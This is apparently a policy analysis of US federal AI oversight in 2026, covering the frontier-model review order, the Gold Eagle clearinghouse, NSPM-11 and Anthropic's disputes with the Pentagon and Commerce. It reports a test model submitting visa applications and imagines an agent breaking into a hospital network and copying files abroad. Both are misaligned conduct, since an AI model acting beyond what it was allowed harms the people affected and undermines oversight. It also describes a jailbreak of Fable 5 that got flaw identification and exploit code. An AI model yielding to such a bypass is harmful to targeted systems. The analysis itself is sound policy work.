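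The charter also proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies to report breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. The members discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting, so Michael's system could start as voluntary and the Force could recommend a legal duty later. Curi reported that Kupor suggested another possible outcome, dividing AI regulation among existing agencies. Kupor warned against fixing rules based on what officials know now, because the technology changes too fast. That is a good reason to avoid writing a particular test score into law, but a weaker objection to a duty to report break-ins, which would stay useful as models changed.

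### The Force's powers and its first results

Around the time of the first meeting, the Force's leaders warned AI companies that late notification and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". They were responding to an incident in which a test model from Anthropic had submitted visa applications. The Force cannot punish anyone itself, and Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing.

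The Justice Department had prepared for this on 13 October, when Attorney General Todd Blanche set up a task force and made it the department's main contact with Clayton's group. It absorbed an AI task force that his predecessor, Pam Bondi, had announced in January. The new task force includes the FBI and the department's National Security Division, and it resolves overlaps when several offices investigate the same conduct. If the task force asks, prosecutors must tell it when they are opening an AI-related investigation and again before they bring charges or settle, except in an emergency.

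National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that Blanche's memorandum concentrates on foreign governments, criminal organisations and fraudsters who misuse AI. Those cases are easier to prosecute than an accident at an AI company. If an agent breaks into a computer system during a test without any employee intending it, prosecutors may struggle to show that anyone committed a crime. The task force would then have to rely on the FTC, or on pressure from a large customer, to back up its warning to companies.

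The Force has 120 days to report to Trump. Stan dates the start from the first meeting, which puts the deadline at 12 February 2027. The report is also to cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible costs of too much regulation.

The closest thing to an interim finding came on 3 December, when members of the Force met the six companies that had signed the Accord. They discussed recent discoveries by AI companies that are relevant to cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House said that these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". But officials were repeating an earlier government assessment, so their statement is weak evidence of how far the Force's own study has progressed.

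### Would the NSC do the job better?

Suppose a company discovers that one of its AI agents has broken into a hospital group's network and copied files to a server abroad. CISA would want to help the hospitals, and the FBI would want to preserve evidence. The NSA might want to watch the foreign server, which could mean asking everyone else not to disturb it. CAISI would want the model's records to test other models for the same behaviour. If all four call the company separately, its engineers will spend the first day answering the same questions, and one agency may ask for something that ruins another's work.

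An NSC working-level committee is designed to handle this kind of conflict. Its chair works for none of the four agencies, and its members have the security clearances to discuss the foreign server. If they can't agree, they can follow written rules for referring the question to more senior officials. The committee's staff would also still be there a year later to check whether the agencies had kept their promises.

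Clayton's Force has no comparable public written procedure, and its leaders also hold other demanding jobs. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objected that it lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress, and her colleague Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would amount to more than public relations. The NSC would meet only part of Trahan's objection. Congress created it, but like the Force, it cannot order an AI company to do anything.

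There is also an argument against putting an intelligence chief in charge. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that Clayton now leads discussions on domestic technology and economic policy. Intelligence agencies are supposed to give policymakers the facts, including those that undermine a policy. An official who oversees the evidence and also leads the policy has a reason to prefer evidence that supports it. Companies and their customers may also worry about what else the intelligence agencies will do with the access they get. In Clayton's favour, he knows how financial regulators work and has cited the risk-management methods of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve as models for AI.

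The best argument for a special task force is that the commerce secretary, the science adviser and the chairman of the FTC all have a part in AI policy but no regular seats on the NSC. The NSC's voting rules were also unlikely to produce agreement among such divided officials, because one formal objection would have sent each dispute to Trump, who was already settling the big ones himself. A task force with a deadline can at least make the rival camps write down a common plan, and it can ask outsiders such as Rice to judge that plan.

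A temporary body suits that kind of work, which is mostly deciding which agency should do what. It is much less suited to handling incident reports and supervising company promises, because that work has no end date. The Accord's signatories aim to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place, and to have board committees meet to review compliance, by 31 January 2027. If the Force closes on 12 February, it will have had twelve days to look at the results. A permanent office will then have to take over this work, most likely the NSC staff, which may by then include the White House's cyber team.

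## How does the voluntary review of new models work?

A developer can ask the federal government whether its new model is capable enough at hacking to count as a covered frontier model. If it is, the developer can give federal agencies access for up to 30 days, then let "trusted partners" such as banks and utilities use it before releasing it to the public. Trump set out this process in Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Officials finished the detailed rules two months later but did not publish them, so outsiders know them mainly through people who attended briefings.

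### From Mythos to the order

The scheme closely resembles what Anthropic did in April, when it gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding software flaws. A flaw stays dangerous until someone reports it, the software's maintainers write and test a patch, and the organisations that use the software install it. If everyone gets the model at once, attackers can start searching for flaws on the same day as defenders. Anthropic's restricted release gave some defenders a head start.

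Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported on 5 May, four weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos's capabilities and that Chinese developers were racing to catch up. One company's restraint gives defenders only as much time as its competitors need to match its model, which is a reason for the government to organise early access across the industry.

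Some people doubted that Mythos was so dangerous. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reported a claim that the flaws it found were minor and already known, and that publicly available models could find them too. If so, holding Mythos back did little to improve security. But that claim is only about finding flaws, and Mythos had also completed the British AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network.

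By early May the White House was weighing an executive order, and Trump's supporters disagreed about what it should contain. Axios reported on 18 May that more than 60 of his allies, including Steve Bannon, had urged him to have the government test and approve the most powerful models before release, which would have been a licensing system. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026), a client note from the law firm Jenner & Block, reports that the White House called off the signing of an earlier version at the last moment, after technology executives had gathered for the ceremony. This was apparently the draft that David Sacks had asked Trump to drop. The order Trump signed in June asks companies for access but does not require anyone's approval.

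### What the order provides

Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and set the threshold for covered models. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers where appropriate, so a company might learn how its model performed without learning the threshold.

The director of the NSA makes the "determination", which could mean setting the threshold, judging individual models, or both. Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, takes it to mean both. That seems sensible, since a threshold has no effect until somebody applies it to a model.

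A developer can ask whether a model still under development qualifies. The developer can then offer the agencies access to the model and work with them to choose the trusted partners. The Federal Register text contains no penalty for a developer that does none of this.

The order makes access subject to "appropriate" protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property. These must also guard against people with legitimate access stealing or leaking the model, and limit what officials may use it for and disclose. But Trump did not define "appropriate" or specify whether "access" means handing over the model's weights or letting officials use it on the company's servers.

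The order's final section also rules out any right that a company could enforce in court. If an official leaked a model, the developer could not sue for a breach of the order itself and would have to rely on a signed agreement with the government or on another law.

The order sets no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Their early access is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. In the order, Trump also told the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". Small organisations could therefore become partners.

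The clause ruling out compulsory licensing only prevents officials from treating the order's section on frontier models as authority for a licensing requirement. It does not stop an agency from restricting a model under another law, as the Commerce Department did with export controls ten days after Trump signed the order.

### A model's calendar

The order gives agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before its developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is itself the first trusted partner. The public gets access last, after the remaining partners. News reports often describe the period instead as the last 30 days before public release, as Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) did in June.

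Suppose a developer expects its new model to be covered and plans to give trusted partners six weeks of access to it. The dates below are invented.

| Date in 2027 | Step | What the order specifies |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February | The developer asks whether the model is covered | No deadline for an answer |
| 26 February | The NSA director decides that it is | Which officials the director consults |
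| 1 March | Federal agencies get access | Up to 30 days before the other partners |
| 31 March | Trusted partners get access | No minimum or maximum for this stage |
| 12 May | The developer releases the model to the public | No approval needed |

The agencies first get access to this model 72 days before the public does. If the 30 days were counted back from public release instead, the developer could launch on 31 March. The partners would then have to find and repair flaws during the agencies' 30 days or go without a head start.

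The six-week figure is a guess, and the one recent example took less time. In June, before the framework was complete, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank.

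The length of the window also affects what agencies can learn. A month is enough to run many automated hacking tests, but the largest published trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology took eight weeks. Agencies could not finish a similar trial before the partners received the model. The Congressional Research Service warned that the review could be too short to identify some risks.

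A slow answer in February could delay the developer as much as the review itself does. If the developer retrained the model in April, after the agencies had finished, the version on sale in May might differ from the one they tested, and the order has no rule about retesting.

### The clearinghouse for software flaws

Early access is useful only if defenders can deal with what the models find. The Treasury's clearinghouse, which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure join voluntarily, is meant to help them do that. The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after the order's deadline.

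Two AI companies might, for example, scan the same widely used file-transfer program. Both models might find a real flaw, but each might also produce dozens of mistaken reports. Without coordination, the program's maintainers would have to check every report, and one company might publish the flaw before the other had helped fix it. Under the order, the clearinghouse coordinates the scanning so that the companies don't interfere with each other. It then confirms which flaws are real, decides which need fixing first and helps distribute the patches.

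There is little public evidence of what Gold Eagle has achieved. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the non-profit's lawsuit for government records, quotes the White House as saying at the launch that it had "already begun to intake and prioritize" flaws from different industries. That statement is not evidence that any flaws were fixed. The White House did not name the participating companies or publish the terms of their participation. Funding is also uncertain, as the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had made no specific request for clearinghouse funding in its 2027 budget.

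Gold Eagle also depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which keeps expiring. The law, which is separate from the agency CISA despite sharing its initials, gives companies some protection from lawsuits and public disclosure when they share information about cyber threats. Without it, a bank's lawyers might tell its engineers not to disclose a flaw. A senior official said at Gold Eagle's launch that if Congress did not renew the law, "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

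The law lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025 and was later extended to 30 September 2026, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), filed on 1 September. In August the Senate voted to extend it to 11 December as part of a temporary spending bill, and Protect Democracy expected the House to accept that version. The House had separately put a ten-year extension into its annual defence bill. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, said he would not let a renewal advance without unrelated policy changes. A company deciding whether to connect its systems to Gold Eagle could reasonably want more than a few months of legal protection.

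### The unpublished framework

In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed basic questions as still unsettled, including how the review would work, what counted as a frontier model and whether participation was really voluntary. The administration met its 1 August deadline. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete, but said that just because it was unclassified did not mean officials would "broadcast" it to everyone.

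Companies saw the framework the next day. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among those at the White House meeting, and that the companies there agreed to the arrangement. According to Semafor, officials told the firms that they would not release the framework and that they planned a public event to promote it later in the month. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that outsiders did not know who had access to it.

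Axios gave the fullest account of the contents, based on several people briefed at the meetings:

- A covered frontier model is a closed-source system with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
- During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees' access to it is limited.
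- Officials from various parts of the administration take part in the review.
- Companies should submit models that are as close to release as possible.

If this account is accurate, the framework differs from the order in two ways. The order covers models based on their cyber capabilities. The framework's "national security risk" could also include biological weapons, though officials may be using a broad phrase for the same cyber test. The framework also leaves out open-weight models, while the order applies to AI models in general.

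The limit on employees could burden developers. Nolan takes it to apply to the company's own staff, who often use an unreleased model for months before customers do. A strict limit would reduce the chance of theft or an accident inside the company during the review, but it would also make it harder for the company's engineers to fix whatever the agencies found. Only the briefed companies have seen the wording that determines how strict the limit is.

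The framework leaves out open-weight models, for which an earlier check would be most valuable because nobody can recall them after release. But the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, and a voluntary American framework would not reach them anyway. A source told Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which China doesn't care about. This explains the exclusion of Chinese models, but not of open-weight models from American developers such as Nvidia. Officials told companies that they were considering adding open-weight models later, according to the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

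It is unclear which models the agencies have reviewed under the completed framework. GPT-5.6 had its limited release before the framework existed. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, about a month after officials completed the framework, so it is an obvious candidate, but the timing alone does not show that it was reviewed. Protect Democracy believes that reviews are under way, but it is suing partly because it cannot see them.

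### Does the NSA or Commerce run the reviews?

Under the order, the director of the NSA decides whether a model is covered. Although the Commerce Department often appears in news about model releases, its only role in designing the reviews is to be consulted, through the director of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI, as Axios noted in June.

The Commerce Department also deals with these companies outside the framework. CAISI tests models under its own voluntary agreements, some of which are two years older than the framework, and the department's export-control bureau can restrict who gets access to a model. Neither activity depends on whether the NSA director has designated the model as covered. A company might therefore show the same new model to CAISI under their agreement and to the NSA under the framework.

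The two roles could also be part of a single review. If officials from several agencies take part, as Axios reported, CAISI could do some of the testing while the NSA director makes the formal decision. Outsiders cannot tell whether the framework works that way without seeing its text. A developer needs to know which official can declare the review finished and whether another agency can then ask for more time.

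### Should the rules be secret?

On 9 September a coalition of 28 groups wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework. The letter, hosted by the AI policy non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), has signatories that seldom agree on regulation, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen and the conservative Americans for Prosperity. The coalition accepts that the government may need to withhold some parts, but wants it to publish the standards, requirements and structure.

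The White House did not answer when Semafor asked for its reasons. The Daily Signal reports two defences of the secrecy: that national security requires it and that the document will keep changing.

National security is a good reason to hide the benchmark. It may also justify hiding the names of some trusted partners, since a foreign spy service could use the list to find organisations that hold the model. It is a poor reason to hide how a company applies, how long a review lasts or how to appeal a decision. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told the Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. The possibility of change is an even weaker reason for secrecy, because agencies regularly publish guidance and revise it later, and companies following an old version need to know when it changes.

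Secrecy about partners also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refusing the Democratic National Committee, though it offers no evidence that anything like this has happened. In a more ordinary case, a bank could have months less than a competitor to prepare for a new model and never find out that it could have applied for early access.

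In their August letter, the Democratic senators add that clear standards would preserve the incentive to build and use trusted American models (Sen. Gillibrand's office, 2026). A hospital, for example, may hesitate to buy an AI product if it can't tell what would lead the government to restrict it.

### Who gains, and who can stay away?

*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source AI companies out of its conversations. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes how this could benefit large developers, who know what to submit and how to prepare, while start-ups have to guess. Customers may also come to see reviewed models as government-approved and avoid others.

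Nolan noted that staying outside the framework could also help companies that are trying to catch up, because they do not have to hold back a launch for 30 days or let officials examine their product. Whether joining or staying out helps a company more depends on its buyers. A bank with strict security rules may insist on a reviewed model, while a small software firm probably cares more about price. Either way, publishing the rules would reduce the advantage of having attended the briefing, and it would cost the government little.

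The Congressional Research Service raised the concern that the review will have gaps if major developers decline to take part. Semafor found that people in the industry worried about this too, because firms that know little about the framework may not volunteer for it.

Other critics think companies have no real choice about taking part. The Center for American Progress calls the framework "voluntary" in name only, because the administration had already used export controls against Anthropic. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, told Semafor that the framework was a "de facto licensing regime".

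These objections are compatible because they apply to different companies. A large developer with federal contracts and customers abroad has a lot to lose by refusing, so the framework may work much like a licence for that company. A start-up with neither may ignore it, and a Chinese developer certainly can. The government could end up with close control over the companies that already cooperate with it and almost none over the rest.

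### Separating the judge from the rule-maker

Liu's objection that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and applies it would still apply if the White House published the framework. There is a practical argument for the arrangement, since the NSA has experts in hacking and can handle secrets, and a single decision-maker can act within 30 days. But the agency also gathers intelligence, sometimes by exploiting flaws in foreign systems. A model that finds such flaws would be useful to it, which gives it a reason to call a borderline model covered.

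Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors. She names four candidates with experience in AI and cybersecurity: centres at MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. She compares the arrangement to FedRAMP, the programme through which the government checks the security of cloud services before agencies use them.

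The centres would be less independent of the government than of AI developers, because they already work for some of the agencies whose judgments they would be checking. An assessor who depends on Defense Department contracts may be uncomfortable telling the NSA it has made a mistake. The arrangement would still be an improvement, because a second group of experts would see the evidence and could record any disagreement in writing.

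Liu wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. For example, any water utility might qualify if it serves more than 50,000 people and can install an urgent patch within three days. A utility could then check whether it qualified and complain if officials turned it down, even though the list of accepted partners would stay secret. Officials would also find it harder to favour a political ally that ran no critical infrastructure. Smaller utilities without the staff to install patches that quickly would still need help from CISA.

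## What has happened when companies and the government disagreed?

Anthropic refused the federal government twice in 2026. It insisted on keeping some of its own limits on the Defense Department's use of its Claude models, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk. In June, it refused to withdraw a new model that officials considered unsafe, and a Commerce Department order led it to shut the model down the same day. Two weeks later, officials asked OpenAI to hold back the general release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed, and the public waited 13 days for the model.

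### Anthropic's limits on military use

The Defense Department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers, and that September it insisted on having the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks its targets without a person deciding. This chronology is Anthropic's own account, from a later court petition summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) describes the same two limits and adds that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025.

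The department was not asking to break the law, but its position differs from Anthropic's where the law permits something that Anthropic would not. For example, an intelligence office might buy location records from commercial data brokers and want a model to turn them into profiles of millions of Americans. If no statute forbids this, it would be allowed under "all lawful uses" but not under Anthropic's limit. For weapons, some of the restrictions come from the department's own directive on autonomy. The defense secretary can rewrite that directive, but Anthropic's limit would still apply.

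The department has a good argument that elected leaders and the commanders under them should decide how Claude is used, because they answer for how the military fights and a software supplier does not. A practical worry is that Claude could refuse a task in the middle of an operation that officers had planned around it, because Anthropic builds its restrictions into the model. When a shell manufacturer refuses to sell, by contrast, the army finds out before the battle and can buy elsewhere.

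The talks failed. In February 2026 Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On 4 March Hegseth sent the company two notices, each designating it a supply-chain risk under a different law. Anthropic challenged them in separate courts.

| Law behind the designation | Court | Ruling | What followed |
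|---|---|---|---|
| 41 U.S.C. 4713, on supply-chain risks in federal purchasing | US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit | Upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |
| 10 U.S.C. 3252, on supply-chain risks in defence purchasing | Federal district court in San Francisco | Struck down the designation in August | The ruling was still in effect on 25 September |

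The surviving designation hurts Anthropic more than a cancelled contract would. The department can remove Claude from its own systems and also forbid contractors to use Anthropic's products in their work for it. An engineering firm that uses Claude to check code for a missile would have to switch to another model for that project, but could keep using Claude for a civilian customer. The D.C. ruling does not stop other federal agencies from buying Anthropic's products.

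In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. She wrote that its actions came from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" and that it had no articulable basis for believing the company would sabotage its model, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

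Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, the majority in the D.C. case, had "no quarrel" with her conclusions but held that the law they were applying does not require a bad motive. They accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but based their decision on "what Anthropic does". The company puts restrictions into Claude, and the judges thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would use the model's design to block work the department considered authorised and necessary.

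The law's definition of a supply-chain risk covers sabotage and the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the judges disagreed largely about what that phrase means. The majority read it to mean "arrange, operate, or control", which describes what Anthropic does when it trains Claude to refuse a task. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, did not think the law treated "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as such a risk.

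The majority's reading fits the department's practical problem, because a mission fails in the same way whether the supplier is hostile or acting on principle. But the reading is very broad, since almost every software company arranges or controls how its product works, and many suspend customers who break their terms of use. Anthropic makes this objection in its petition, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

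Anthropic also complains that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The majority found any such failure harmless because a response would not have changed his decision. That is hard to know in advance, since the company might have offered a compromise, such as a promise not to change the military's version of Claude during an operation.

On 18 November the Trump administration opposed a rehearing of Anthropic's case, telling the D.C. Circuit that it raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to one. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.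 His prediction is an informed guess, because those cases show that the court is willing to reverse such rulings but not how often it turns down requests for a rehearing.

### What NSPM-11 demands of suppliers

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, three months after Hegseth's notices. It does not mention Anthropic, but it adopts much of the department's position in the dispute as policy for all the national security agencies.

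Under its central rule for suppliers, agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that once the military has come to depend on a system, no company can prevent its use, disable it or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, describes the rule a little more loosely, as a ban on doing any of these things without prior approval.

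The memorandum forbids the capability to switch a model off, so a promise never to use it would not be enough. This is a problem for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can stop them. An agency could instead keep a copy on its own classified network and approve each update before installing it. That would protect the agency from a sudden refusal, but it would also delay repairs. If a developer found a serious security flaw, its ordinary customers might get the fix the same day while the military's copy waited for approval.

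The rule is less clear about limits that a model has from the start. A refusal that officials knew about when they accepted the model is not a later modification, but an agency could still argue that the refusal prevents the use of the system. Suppliers and agencies will have to settle this in their contracts. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects the memorandum's general principles to become contract requirements.

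Agency heads must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The clause also covers subcontractors. An agency may terminate a contract for default, meaning the supplier failed to do what it agreed to do, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The word "repeatedly" suggests that one refusal is not enough, but Trump did not specify how many are.

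An agency that still needs the supplier can grant a waiver for up to a year, for example to test a model or to share intelligence about threats. The agency head must personally report each waiver within 30 days to the president's science adviser and the national security adviser. This is one of the few places where Trump's 2026 directives give the national security adviser a defined role in dealing with AI companies. He learns which agencies still depend on a supplier they must drop under the policy, but the clause does not require his approval for the waivers.

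By 3 October, the Defense and Energy departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA were to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced American AI. The government could share intelligence about threats, help vet employees, join red-team exercises and strengthen data centres. The dangers listed in the memorandum include malicious distillation, in which someone trains a copycat model on a better model's answers. Agencies are to coordinate their approaches to each company "when practicable", but Trump put no single office in charge of that.

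**Replacement of NSM-25.** The memorandum immediately rescinded Biden's NSM-25 and its associated guidance. Officials had until 3 September to write a new policy for governing AI in national security systems, issue a classified annex and update the directive on autonomous weapons. EPIC, a privacy organisation, complained in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. Trump did forbid "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but Anthropic's concern was surveillance that the law allows, so this ban would not have resolved the dispute.

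Trump justified the new policy by saying that earlier administrations had "fostered dangerous dependencies on single vendors". He told agencies to bring in models from several suppliers. The Defense Department had already announced agreements in May with eight AI companies for its classified networks. Using several suppliers probably protects the government better than punishing one, because a company's refusal is only an inconvenience if officers can move a task to another model within a day.

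### The order that took Fable 5 offline

One week after Trump signed the memorandum, another department confronted Anthropic over a separate concern. On 9 June, the company had released two versions of a new model. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cyber-defence programme, could use it. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had informed the government of the planned release several times and that nobody had objected.

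Then researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, a way to get around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The times below are in Washington time. Those for 11 and 12 June come mostly from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), whose sources were anonymous.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 June, evening | Amazon tells officials about the jailbreak; at least five other companies also call that night or the next morning |
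| 12 June, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export-control order |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | Commerce allows selected organisations to use Mythos 5; OpenAI gives GPT-5.6 to a small group |
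| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both Anthropic models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

The order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs an export licence for something other companies may still export freely. Commerce had often used such letters to stop particular sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed this one. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including foreign citizens living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

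The letter did not bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic cut off all users because it could not check their nationality in real time. Fortune (2026) described this as the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

### Did Commerce have the power?

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Commerce's regulations let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military intelligence service in countries such as China and Russia.

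Mayer Brown doubts that these grounds support a licence requirement as broad as the letter's. When an accountant in Toronto asks Fable 5 to correct a spreadsheet, for example, the model's weights stay on a server, and only the question and the answer cross the border. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that using software remotely is not an export, provided that no technology or source code is transferred. Members of Congress had also introduced a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if Commerce already had that power. And a rule about military intelligence in a few named countries is an odd basis for a licence requirement that covers users in Canada.

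Commerce's position has some merit. If a model can find unknown security flaws and write code to exploit them, a foreign spy service can do harm with the model's answers alone, without the weights. Older export rules assume that the dangerous item itself has to leave the country. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, sees this as the underlying problem, since developers keep their models in the United States but sell access to the models' abilities worldwide.

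No court had settled the question when Commerce lifted the controls. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, had sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it went beyond what the law allows. With the licence requirement gone, judges may decide there is nothing left to rule on. Commerce could then apply the same legal theory to another model.

### Why the government acted

The administration publicly attributed the export controls to cyber risk and Anthropic's response to it. David Sacks, by then an outside adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to "fix the jail-break or de-deploy the model" and Amodei had refused, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access*. Sacks said the administration then imposed the controls reluctantly. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness"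 in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the danger. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence, and that the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It also argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially stop new releases.

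Anthropic later published more detail in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that older and weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration code.

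Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. But Katie Moussouris, an outside specialist who heads Luta Security, came to a similar view after reading Amazon's report. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. Anthropic had given her the report, so she was not a randomly chosen reviewer.

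Even if both are right, the tests show only that this particular jailbreak gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. Officials may have worried more that somebody had got past the safeguards within three days of release, and that the next person might reach the abilities that had made Anthropic restrict Mythos. Anthropic replied that, after thousands of hours of attempts, no one had found a *universal* jailbreak, one that opens up a whole class of harmful behaviour.

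A person familiar with the matter gave Semafor another explanation, that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). That suspicion would explain why the letter cited foreign military intelligence. But the claim comes from one anonymous person, who could not say which group it was or how it got in. Anthropic also said that the White House never raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak and the controls.

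Some people suspected a third motive, that the administration was punishing Anthropic for refusing to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* mentioned this speculation and noted that nobody had explained why Commerce had singled out Anthropic. Sacks denied any connection to the Pentagon dispute. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not reach Mythos's level.

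The cyber explanation fits the known events best. Amazon's warning about the jailbreak came the evening before the order, and the controls ended after Anthropic blocked it. The dispute over the controls was also settled quickly while the Pentagon's designation remained in force, which counts against the punishment theory. Bad relations may still have played a smaller part by making officials less willing to believe Anthropic when it told them the problem was minor.

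### How the controls ended

The controls lasted 18 days, and Commerce lifted them in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, and he exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5 stayed offline until 30 June, when he wrote in a second letter that neither model needed a licence any longer, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

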